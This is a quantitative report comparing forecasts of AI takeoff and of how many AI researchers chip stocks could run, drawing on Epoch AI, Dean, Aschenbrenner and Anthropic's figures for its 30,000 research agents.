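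Another year of the delay came from adding experiment compute, which the old timelines model had left out. In the new model, extra coders help less and less once they are waiting for experiments, but AI Futures Project is very unsure how soon that happens. Its 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to 201x.

In the model, research taste drives most of the progress after coding is automated. With median inputs, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an earlier paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, largely converts AI improvements into an equivalent increase in the number of parallel workers. AI Futures Project considers the quality of research taste a much more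 natural unit.

That preference seems reasonable for AI that is much better than people at choosing experiments, because average researchers might not make the same choices, however many of them there were. But a count of workers is easier to check against chips and prices, and nobody has a good measure of an AI's research taste.

The 2026 updates used more evidence about present-day AI. In August, AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating how far away the Automated Coder is, one based on how much AI already speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. Neither needs a count of researchers. By November the forecast had moved a long way back towards the original scenario, and AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

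### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The models differ most in how they treat experiment compute, and the people who build them also disagree most about it. A company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, each human-equivalent has only about a fifth of an H100e for experiments. Davidson also warns that progress might have to wait for expensive tests, or for training runs that take months regardless of how many researchers there are.

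Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research would change to suit a world with plenty of labour and few chips. Researchers could waste fewer runs and spend more time on theory and other work that needs little computing. Lifland gives this as one reason he expects a faster takeoff than his own model predicts, since the model doesn't include companies shifting towards such research.

He may be right that the model is too rigid. Its inputs come largely from people's guesses about how their own work would change with ten times more or less computing, or with unlimited coding help. Those guesses are weak evidence about a workforce of AI researchers who are much better than people at designing experiments. But even those researchers may be unable to answer some questions about large models with much less computing than it takes to train one, and an algorithm that works at a small scale can fail at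 a larger one.

Data on what companies buy could help show how well chips substitute for researchers. Computing has become much cheaper, while researchers have not. If the two are poor substitutes, we would expect companies to spend a growing share of their research budgets on people, who are now the scarce input. If they are good substitutes, we would expect spending to shift towards chips. The elasticity of substitution can be estimated from how the ratio of chips to researchers changes as their relative price changes. Such data is more relevant than the evidence from manufacturing plants used in earlier arguments, because factory machines may have little in common with AI experiments.

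It is unclear whether companies should be treated as buying operations or experiments. A single operation on a chip has become far cheaper, but the leading models have also grown, so a test at a fixed fraction of their size now takes more operations. If researchers need a certain number of near-frontier experiments, the price of an experiment has fallen much less than the price of computing, and may not have fallen at all. A company that bought many more chips might have been replacing labour with computing, or trying to run as many experiments as before. The same spending could therefore fit an elasticity of substitution above or below 1. Chip prices are also uncertain because outsiders rarely see bulk discounts.

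METR's model largely avoids the problem because it never reaches full automation. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, effective labour and compute grow at similar rates, so the elasticity has little effect. In the AI Futures Model, AI can take over coding completely, and coding labour can then grow much faster than the supply of chips for experiments. A wrong elasticity could therefore change that model's forecast from a takeoff of months to one of many years.

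## What has been measured: chip stocks and agents in use

The inputs to the counts of AI researchers are easier to check than the elasticities that takeoff models depend on, which nobody can check yet. By late 2026, outsiders had reasonable estimates of how many AI chips existed and which companies were using them, and Anthropic had said how many AI agents were working on its own research.

### The world's chips

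Dean forecast for *AI 2027* that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold per year from 10 million H100e in March 2025. Epoch AI's first total, published in January 2026, was more than 15 million H100e, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That total used Nvidia sales data only through October 2025. By May 2026, the estimate for chips sold by the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

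Chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. The table compares Dean's forecast with both sold and running chips. The figures for sold and running chips are this report's own calculations, except those for December 2025. The calculations for 2025 add up the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Those for 2026 assume that the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold per year, the rate that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for the most recent year.

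| | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Sold | Running, after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million | 7 million |
| December 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| June 2026 | 28 million | 33 million | 26 million |
| December 2026 | 41 million | 53 million | 42 million |

(Dean's figures for 2026 apply his growth rate to his starting point.)

Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is almost exactly right if his "available" chips are those already running, and about 25% too low if he meant chips sold. The data barely distinguish these readings, because most of the estimates for particular chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's chips. It also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects retirements to matter little while the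 stock is growing so fast.

His growth rate looks worse next to Epoch AI's best-known figure, that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). But Epoch AI fitted that trend to quarterly chip sales, including those in the rush after ChatGPT's release. It has since estimated that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

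For the whole stock, the fairest comparison with Dean's growth factor of 2.25 is the 2.6-fold growth of the latest year. Growth at that rate over the two years to the end of 2027 would give a stock of about 140 million H100e instead of his 100 million (own calculation). This factor of 1.4 is small compared with the other uncertainties in these estimates, such as the size of the model.

Spending gives a similar rate. Each year, the large cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70%, and chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective. Together, these imply 2.2-fold annual growth (own calculation), although the stock tripled in 2025. Sales had not stalled by late 2026. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second and about half of what all the chipmakers Epoch AI tracks had sold a year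 earlier (own calculation).

### What single companies use

A company's chip stock is harder to estimate than the world's, because the leading developers rent much of their hardware and rarely say how much. OpenAI is the exception, having disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e.

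Dean guessed 460,000 for OpenAI at the end of 2024 and forecast that the leading company would average 7 million in the first quarter of 2027. A constant growth rate between those figures gives about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (own calculation). That is very close for a forecast from April 2025, but Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is wide enough that he could have been off by 25% in either direction.

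The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers it covers. The last column is an own calculation.

| December 2025 | H100e, median | 90% interval | Share of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5.0% |
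| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.1% |

OpenAI may not have been the leader. Google owned about 5 million H100e, far more than anyone else, but it says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs things like recommendation systems. DeepMind's share is largely a guess. The figure for Anthropic relies on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo from its rival OpenAI. Anthropic spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which would suggest a smaller fleet, but it may have bought much of its capacity late in the year.

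OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which provides an independent check on the estimate of its chip stock. If its fleet grew steadily over the year, it paid about $2 per H100e per hour (own calculation), which is plausible and a little below the $2.50 that Dean assumed. The chip estimate leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add 25%.

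Most of the period covered by Dean's forecast for single companies is still to come, but OpenAI's plans are close to the forecast. Some outsiders expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean roughly four times as many H100e as a year before. For OpenAI that would be about 7 million, the same number that the company in Dean's forecast has at the start of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, and the company in Dean's forecast draws about 10. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts and chips kept improving at a similar rate, it would have about 20 million H100e, the top of Dean's range (own calculation). Delays in building data centres would keep the companies from reaching these figures on time.

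Dean was unsure whether computing would become so concentrated, but OpenAI's share of all the chips sold rose from 5.6% at the end of 2024 to 8.7% a year later. If its fleet keeps growing a third faster than the world's stock, its share will reach about 15% by the end of 2027 (own calculation), the low end of Dean's range of 15% to 20%. Epoch AI points out that this can't go on for long. If the top two developers together had 20% of the world's computing and their fleets grew a third faster than the world's total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their fleets could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

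Dean's forecast of how the company divides its chips has been less accurate. He expected the share serving customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. At OpenAI, that share has risen. According to Epoch AI, the company split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. A company could still use 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, as Dean forecast, with half its chips serving customers. But it would have fewer chips left for the researchers' experiments, which he already expected to be the bottleneck.

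### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Figures for agents in use are much scarcer. The best comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes this as the number on the company's main internal platform, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the number on the most-used one, so the company's total could be higher. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number at the company as over 30,000.

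People supervise these agents. Anthropic rated its research work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

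*AI 2027* has a similar number of agents at about this time. One of its readers quotes the scenario as having 50,000 reliable agents in September 2026, each thinking at 15 times human speed. Anthropic has at least 60% as many agents, with a smaller fleet than OpenAI's at the last count. But the scenario's agents do as much thinking as 750,000 people. If Anthropic's agents write 35 tokens per second, the minimum that Epoch AI required in its study of token supply, they match about 80,000 people at Dean's rate for human thought (own calculation). They may well be faster. Without knowing their speed, it's impossible to say whether Anthropic is close to the scenario or a factor of ten behind it.

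A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds (own calculation). That is slow for software, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, or spend most of the time waiting for a program to finish.

A running agent is clearly worth much less than a researcher. Thirty thousand agents running nonstop work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, more than 12 times the roughly 10,000 people that all the leading AI companies together employed in 2025 (own calculation). If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, Anthropic's staff would have little left to lead, but people still lead or share most of the work. Some of the agents' hours presumably go to failed attempts, waiting, or jobs that nobody would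 have paid a person to do.

The 26% doesn't measure how much faster research goes, either. If Claude did that part instantly and without supervision, METR's formula would give a labour speedup of at most 1.35-fold, however many agents were running (own calculation). Anthropic measured the 26% itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Outside evaluators might be able to check it, because Anthropic plans to let them work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's.

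### How many chips the agents use

There are two rough ways to estimate the chips behind the 30,000 agents, both with numbers from earlier sections:

- By memory: Li and Bye's range for frontier models works out at one to five agents per GB300, if they assumed about 33 million chips. The agents would then need 6,000 to 30,000 GB300s, or 15,000 to 76,000 H100e.
- By cost: Anthropic spent about $22 per hour on each agent in its experiment on AI supervision. At that rate, 30,000 agents cost $660,000 per hour, which rents 264,000 H100e at $2.50 each. If half of the $22 is Anthropic's own profit margin, the number falls to 132,000.

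The range is therefore 15,000 to 264,000 H100e (own calculation). The upper end could be too high, because the agents in the experiment may have had a heavier workload than the average agent on the platform.

The size of Anthropic's fleet in August 2026 is also uncertain. If it had grown fourfold per year, it would have been about 3 million H100e, and the agents would have been using between 0.5% and 9% of it (own calculation). Dean's shares for this kind of use, 1% in 2024 and 6% in 2027, both fall within that range, so this estimate doesn't show whether he was right.

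Anthropic's figures on safety research put another limit on the share of its research computing that AI-run research used. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of all the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing used for research that AI carried out. AI-run research therefore used at most about half of the total, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6% (own calculation). Its share probably includes computing for the experiments that the agents started, as well as for running the agents themselves.

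### Spending on agents at OpenAI

For OpenAI, there is a growth rate but no count of agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson fitted a trend whose slope can change partway through, so the monthly doubling applies only to the most recent period. This dollar value can also rise faster than the number of agents, for example if researchers switch to a more expensive model or give each agent longer jobs.

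No company can double its agents' chip use every month for long. If agents used 1% of OpenAI's chips and the number of chips they used doubled every month, they would need the whole fleet after about eight months, even if the fleet quadrupled every year (own calculation). Well before then, OpenAI would have to choose whether to use its chips for agents, the agents' experiments or customers.

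## The estimates on one scale, and which assumptions separate them

Dean and Aschenbrenner make similar estimates of how much work each chip can do, after allowing for how fast the copies work. One H100e does the work of 54 full-time people in Dean's forecast and 47 to 70 in Aschenbrenner's. Dean forecasts 300,000 AI researchers for early 2027 and Aschenbrenner forecasts 100 million for the same year, a factor of 300 that comes from assuming different numbers of chips and different working speeds. Davidson's count for GPT-4 is also 300,000, but the match with Dean's is misleading because Davidson's copies run on about a fortieth of the chips.

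Except where a source is given, the ratios and orders of magnitude below are own calculations from the forecasters' inputs.

### Workers per chip

The table gives up to three ratios for each estimate that includes or implies a chip stock. Each ratio is per H100e running AI workers, so it excludes chips used for training, experiments or serving customers.

- Copies are sessions running at the same time.
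- People matched are copies multiplied by their speed, using the forecaster's own human token rate.
- Full-time equivalents are people matched multiplied by 4.2, to allow for copies running nonstop.

Epoch AI's count of digital workers already includes a factor of 3 for running day and night, so the only adjustment left is a factor of 1.4 for weekends. A cell is empty where the forecaster gives no number of copies or no speed.

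| Estimate | Chips running AI workers (H100e) | Copies per H100e | People matched per H100e | Full-time equivalents per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 7,500–10,000 | 30–40 | 30–40 | 130–170 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 5–7.5 million | 2.2–3.3 | 11–17 | 47–70 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 400,000 | 0.75 | 13 | 54 |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 1 million | 0.6 | 19 | 81 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 480,000 | | 4.9 | 20 |
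| Brain method, on the same chips | 480,000 | | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Milkweed, 2025 | 4 million | | 2 | 8.4 |
| Chip method for 2030 | 102 million | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 83 million | 0.4–2 | | |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83 million | 23 | | |

Two of the chip stocks are inferred. Davidson gives the speed of GPT-4's cluster but not how many chips it had, so the range assumes 30% to 40% utilisation. Dean uses those two values in different parts of his forecast. For Li and Bye, 33 million GB300s at about 2.5 H100e each make 83 million H100e.

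The published counts range from 300,000 to Li and Bye's 8 billion, a spread of 4.4 orders of magnitude. Per chip, the estimates range from 0.8 to 170 full-time equivalents, a spread of 2.3 orders of magnitude. So about half of the spread in the published counts, in orders of magnitude, comes from how many chips each forecaster assumed and what they counted. The ranking also changes, since Davidson's count is one of the two smallest but his per-chip estimate is the highest.

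Epoch AI's central estimate is 15 digital workers per H100e before adjusting for weekends, with an interval from 0.8 to 625. After the adjustment, the interval runs from 1.2 to 875, which is wide enough to include most of the other estimates.

Only Epoch AI and Milkweed allow for the extra tokens a model needs to do a person's job. *AI 2027* makes a different adjustment, counting four copies as one top coder. Applying that ratio to Dean's estimate would lower it from 54 to about 14, a little below Epoch AI's 20.

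The cost of running agents gives a rough check on the number of copies. Dean expects the leading company to spend $20 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2027, or about $1.75 per hour for each copy. Anthropic spent about $22 per hour on each agent in its experiment on AI supervision. At $2.50 per H100e per hour, that would be 0.11 copies per H100e, or 0.23 if half of the $22 was profit. Dean's estimate of 0.75 is three to seven times higher. His copies also generate text much faster than most agents today, so the gap in work done may be larger.

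### What an H100e leaves out

Dean defines the H100e by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Epoch AI defines it by peak 8-bit operations per second. The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so they need no conversion.

A bigger problem is that the same amount of arithmetic can support different numbers of agents, depending on the chip. In the AA-AgentPerf results that Wccftech reports, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents, 41 times as many as an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. After adjusting for the GB300's 2.5 times faster arithmetic, it still ran 16 times as many. Li's index puts the difference at about threefold, which is still half an order of magnitude.

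Each ratio in the table therefore applies only to the chips that its forecaster had in mind. It would be a mistake to multiply Davidson's 30 to 40 copies by the world's stock of H100e in 2026, even if the model were still GPT-4.

### The same human in every row

Aschenbrenner and Dean reach similar numbers of workers per chip from very different inputs. Aschenbrenner's prices imply that a chip produces about one-seventh as many tokens as in Dean's estimate. But Aschenbrenner assumes that humans think at one-eighth the speed Dean assumes, so the two differences roughly cancel.

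Using the same human token rate for every estimate removes that effect. The next table does this at two rates, 8.3 tokens per second (Epoch AI's figure for thinking speed) and 94 tokens per second (the rate implied by its estimate of 7 million digital workers). The table also has two rows for models that serve ordinary requests.

| Basis | Tokens per second per H100e | Full-time equivalents at 8.3 tokens per second | At 94 tokens per second |
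|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300–400 | 150–200 | 13–18 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 19–28 | 9–14 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 170 | 87 | 7.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 460 | 230 | 20 |
| Chip method for 2030 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Dean, OpenAI's service in 2024 | 150 | 78 | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, coding agents | 750 | 380 | 33 |

The row for OpenAI's service comes from the 2024 part of Dean's forecast. He estimates that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers, and that these chips processed about 2 trillion tokens a day, half of them output. As a check, he starts from Sam Altman's statement in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. He then guesses that this roughly tripled by the middle of the year and quadrupled when OpenAI released its reasoning models.

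Apart from Aschenbrenner's row and the one for 2030, the estimates of output per chip lie between 150 and 750 tokens per second. This fivefold range is surprisingly narrow, given that the models use from 32 billion parameters per token (Kimi) to 10 trillion (Dean's).

Aschenbrenner's estimate is an exception because it starts from a price, which also has to cover profit and idle chips. The 2030 figure is the other exception because it assumes a model with 100 times GPT-4's parameters, running on chips no more efficient than today's.

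AA-AgentPerf gives some support to the middle of the range. NVIDIA reports results at two required speeds, 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. If the GB300's 57.5 agents each write 20 tokens per second, it produces about 450 tokens per second per H100e. If they each write 60, it produces about 1,400. Both totals are upper limits, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish.

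Throughput figures from such benchmarks can include text that the server already has in its cache. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, for example, defines total server throughput as input plus output, and counts cached text as input. Most of the tokens agents process are cached input. Tom's Hardware cites a call-centre consultancy where 96% of the input to its Claude Code agents in September was old conversation being reread, which made the total input 25 times the new input. Dividing such a total by a human's thinking speed would count rereading as thinking and greatly overstate the size of the workforce.

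The column for 94 tokens per second equates one human researcher with the same token rate in every estimate. I would not use it to predict what Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model could do, because the rate describes GPT-5 on the tasks of 2025, and a better model might need fewer tokens for the same work.

### Splitting the gaps

Every estimate multiplies or divides the same few quantities, so the factor separating any two counts is the product of the factors contributed by their differing inputs. In orders of magnitude, these contributions add. The table starts from Dean's 300,000 copies in early 2027 and shows how much each changed input contributes to the difference between that count and three others. A plus sign means the change raises the count. Because of rounding, the entries in a column may differ from its total by 0.1.

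| Change from Dean's assumption | To Davidson's 300,000 | To Epoch AI's 7 million | To Aschenbrenner's 83 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | −2.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Share of chips running AI workers | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| FLOP per token | +1.3 | +1.6 | −0.9, including utilisation |
| Arithmetic achieved per chip (utilisation and number format) | −1.1 | −1.2 | |
| Human token rate | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
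| Counting people instead of copies (speed) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Hours | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | +1.4 | +2.4 |

(Aschenbrenner's 83 million is his 100 million without the rounding. The calculation takes his 30 million A100s as 12 million H100e and Davidson's cluster as 10,000.)

Davidson and Dean reach the same count from almost entirely different assumptions. Dean assumes a company with 700 times as many chips. It uses 6% of them for AI researchers, runs a model that needs 20 times as much arithmetic per token, and has each copy work at 17 times human speed. He also expects each chip to do far more arithmetic. These differences add up to almost eight orders of magnitude if you ignore whether each one raises or lowers the count, but they happen to cancel.

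Dean's and Aschenbrenner's estimates differ almost entirely because of what they count and how many chips they allow. Counting people instead of copies accounts for 1.2 orders of magnitude of the gap, and the share of chips accounts for another 0.9. Their technical assumptions, about tokens per chip and human thinking, differ by nearly as much, but in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel.

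The gap between Dean's 300,000 copies and Li and Bye's 8 billion employees is much larger, at 4.4 orders of magnitude. Counting the whole world's chips instead of one company's adds 1.1, using all of them instead of a fraction adds 1.2, and converting to full-time hours adds 0.6. The remaining 1.5 comes from assuming a model and chips that let 23 agents share an H100e, compared with 0.75 of a copy in Dean's forecast. With Li and Bye's frontier models, each H100e runs 0.4 to 2 agents, which is about the same as in Dean's forecast.

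### From 300,000 copies to 7 million digital workers

Dean and Epoch AI both publish enough of their inputs for us to trace every step from Dean's forecast to Epoch AI's estimate. Each row changes one input and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Factor | Count after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's copies in early 2027 | | 300,000 |
| Count people instead of copies | × 17 | 5.2 million |
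| Chips running AI workers: 400,000 to 480,000 H100e | × 1.2 | 6.2 million |
| FLOP per token: 2 × 10^13 to 5.3 × 10^11 | × 38 | 236 million |
| FLOP per second achieved per H100e: 3.5 × 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^14 | ÷ 14 | 16.5 million |
| Human token rate: 13.3 to 94 per second | ÷ 7.1 | 2.3 million |
| Count eight-hour working days | × 3 | 7 million |

Dean and Epoch AI use similar numbers of chips by coincidence. Dean takes 6% of a forecast fleet of 7 million H100 equivalents, or 420,000, and Epoch AI takes 44% of the 1.1 million that it thought OpenAI had in 2025, or about 480,000.

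The estimates differ most in how much computation they assume per token. Dean's model uses 33 to 200 times as much per token as GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. The factor of 38 in the table uses a GPT-5 figure calculated by dividing Epoch AI's 10^25 FLOP per day by its median of 19 trillion tokens. That figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range.

Dean's model needs 38 times as much computation per token as Epoch AI's, but the estimated outputs differ less than threefold, at 170 tokens per second per H100e for Dean and 460 for Epoch AI. Dean's estimate requires the chips to run at 86% of their peak speed with 4-bit numbers, whereas Epoch AI's amounts to 12% of the peak with 8-bit numbers. Dean's higher utilisation makes the difference in output seven times smaller than the difference in computation, and the shorter numbers halve it again.

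The 86% utilisation in Dean's estimate is a by-product of his method. He calculated the speed of his copies from memory bandwidth and never checked it against how much arithmetic the chips can do. The same comparison looks less strange in terms of memory, where his chips read about 42 gigabytes for each token and have 7.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth per H100e.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 at about 70 million terabytes per second. That is 3.5 terabytes per second for each of the 20 million H100e sold by then. At 460 tokens per second, a chip with that bandwidth can read at most 7.6 gigabytes per token. Dean's model therefore reads at least five or six times as much memory per token as Epoch AI's GPT-5, but he assumes chips with twice the bandwidth, which leaves the same gap of less than threefold.

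Dean may also assume too much bandwidth for chips in 2027. Bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold per year and arithmetic 3.3-fold. If both trends continued, the average H100e sold would have about 4.5 terabytes per second by early 2027, and Dean's output would fall from 170 tokens per second to about 110. His company could still have better chips than average, since he assumes it designs its own for this purpose.

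To see how little the agreement on tokens per chip proves, take Dean's forecast and replace only one of the two inputs with Epoch AI's:

- With Epoch AI's cost per token and Dean's arithmetic speed, each H100e produces about 6,600 tokens per second. At 230 tokens per second each, his chips run 11 million copies.
- With Dean's cost per token and Epoch AI's arithmetic speed, each H100e produces 12 tokens per second, and his chips run 21,000 copies.

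Correcting only one of these two assumptions in Dean's forecast gives results that differ by a factor of more than 500, depending on which one is corrected. Correcting only the model size, which was larger than that of any model in use, suggests he counted far too few copies, while correcting only the utilisation suggests he counted far too many. Both assumptions are real problems, but they push the count in opposite directions, so the forecast might still be about right.

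I think Dean's 2027 forecast of tokens per chip is probably about right if the first AI researchers are no bigger than the models of 2025. By his figures, OpenAI's service in 2024 produced about 150 output tokens per second on each H100 with models like GPT-4o, which he assumes has 200 billion active parameters. He forecasts almost the same output per chip in 2027 from a model 50 times as large. The larger model would reach that output only if a chip that nobody has built ran close to its limit.

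The assumed human token rate has a similar offsetting effect. Dean's copies work at 17 times human speed if a person thinks at 13.3 tokens per second. If a person thinks at 94 tokens per second, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the copies work at 2.4 times human speed, and 300,000 of them match about 730,000 people. Dean's full-time equivalents per H100e then fall from 54 to 7.7. The gap with Epoch AI's 20 is again less than threefold, but Epoch AI's figure is now higher.

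### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how far apart the forecasters are. It leaves out the brain method and the 2030 projection.

| Assumption | Range in the estimates | Orders of magnitude | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 10,000 to 83 million H100e | 3.9 | Mostly a choice of company and year |
| FLOP per token | 10^11 to 2 × 10^13 | 2.3 | Measurement, for models that exist |
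| Human token rate | 1.7 to 280 per second | 2.2 | Partly a choice, partly measurement |
| Speed | 1 to 32 times human speed | 1.5 | A choice between copies and people |
| Share of chips | 6% to 100% | 1.2 | The company's decision, which it could disclose |
| Arithmetic achieved per chip | 2.4 × 10^14 to 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.2 | Measurement |
| Hours | 1 to 4.2 | 0.6 | A choice of working week |

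The estimates assume different chip stocks, but this is the least interesting disagreement because they are describing different sets of chips. Davidson was writing about the cluster that trained GPT-4, while Li and Bye were writing about the whole world's chips at the end of 2027. For a given company and date, the uncertainty is small. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock in autumn 2025, for example, runs from about 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e, a quarter of an order of magnitude.

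How to count speed and hours is a matter of definition. The same 300,000 copies running at 17 times human speed can be counted as 300,000 workers, 5.2 million or 22 million. No experiment could show which count is right, so forecasters only need to say which one they mean. The choice still matters for research, because 17 researchers may not make the same progress as one researcher working 17 times as fast. It's therefore better to publish the number of copies and their speed separately, as Dean does.

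The human token rate depends on both a definition and a measurement. It can be defined by how fast a person thinks or by how many tokens a task takes, and moving from Epoch AI's 8.3 tokens per second to its implied 94 lowers the estimated number of researchers by about a factor of ten. Tokens per task are easier to measure than thinking speed, for which estimates range from 1.7 to 13.3 tokens per second. I don't see how anyone would settle on a thinking speed, because there is no agreed number of tokens in a stream of thought.

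Measurements so far range from 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work on METR's hour-long tasks, and Ord's costs suggest up to 3,300 on two-hour tasks. If you fix the company, the date and the unit, this ratio looks to me like the largest uncertainty that someone could reduce now. Reducing it would take tests on real research, people's times for the same work, and a rule for handling failed attempts.

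FLOP per token and utilisation should be even easier to settle, at least for the companies. Only their combined effect matters for the count, so a developer could settle both for a given model, without revealing its size, by publishing how many output tokens its agents wrote in a week and how many chips they used. Outsiders would then not have to judge two extreme assumptions separately, as they do in Dean's forecast, even though most of their effect cancels. The figure would still depend on the length of the texts. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, output per H100e falls from about 2,500 tokens per second with short inputs to about 60 with very long ones, a drop of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

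Companies decide what share of their chips to use for AI researchers, and they can change it from month to month. Anthropic's 30,000 agents probably used between 0.5% and 9% of its fleet in August 2026, a range about as wide as that between the forecasts. Anthropic presumably knows the actual share. What counts as running a researcher matters less than it might seem. Dean, for example, separately counts the compute for a less compute-intensive model that checks about half of what the copies write, but by his rule of thumb this adds only 5%.

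No one can yet measure the size of the first model that can do a researcher's job, because that model doesn't exist. If it is like GPT-5, each token will take 33 to 200 times less arithmetic than Dean assumed. If it needs 10 trillion parameters, counts of AI researchers based on measurements of today's models will be much too high. Forecasters can disagree about the model's size by up to 2.3 orders of magnitude without any of them misreading the evidence.

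## How many chips a research workforce of a given size would need

The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people. Dividing 10,000 by the number of full-time workers one H100e supports gives the number of chips that could run an AI replacement for that workforce. Dean's figures for early 2027 give about 185 H100e, or 23 eight-chip servers. The brain method gives about 9,900 H100e.

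The table shows how many chips a research workforce would need under each estimate. The numbers of chips and workers are this report's own calculations unless a source is given. The last column counts each running copy as one researcher, whatever its speed, and is empty where a forecaster gives no number of copies.

| Estimate | H100e for 1,000 full-time researchers | H100e for 10,000 | H100e for 10,000 running copies |
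|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 6–8 | 60–80 | 250–330 |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 12 | 120 | 16,700 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 14–21 | 140–210 | 3,000–4,500 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 18 | 185 | 13,300 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 49 | 490 | |
| Milkweed, 2025 | 120 | 1,200 | |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 120–590 | 1,200–5,900 | 4,900–25,000 |
| Brain method | 990 | 9,900 | 41,000 |
| Chip method for 2030 | 1,240 | 12,400 | 52,000 |

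Dean's 185 accounts for his copies' speed and nonstop work, while his 13,300 counts each copy as one person. The brain method's 41,000 also counts each simulated worker as one person, so it is comparable to the 13,300, not the 185. Epoch AI's unit is a digital worker who works eight hours a day, seven days a week, and 10,000 of them need about 700 H100e.

The rows also differ in how much work one researcher is assumed to do. If four of Dean's copies do the work of one good coder, as *AI 2027* assumes, his figure rises from 185 to about 740.

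Anthropic's spending of about $22 per hour on each research agent implies that 10,000 agents would need between 44,000 and 88,000 H100e, more than most of the figures in the table.

### The whole model has to fit

The ratios come from fleets of thousands or millions of chips, and they don't hold for small fleets. A model can't produce any tokens until all its parameters are in memory. At 4 bits each, the 10 trillion parameters of Dean's early-2027 model take up 5 terabytes. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 63 chips. The 18 H100e that his ratio gives for 1,000 researchers would hold less than a third of the model.

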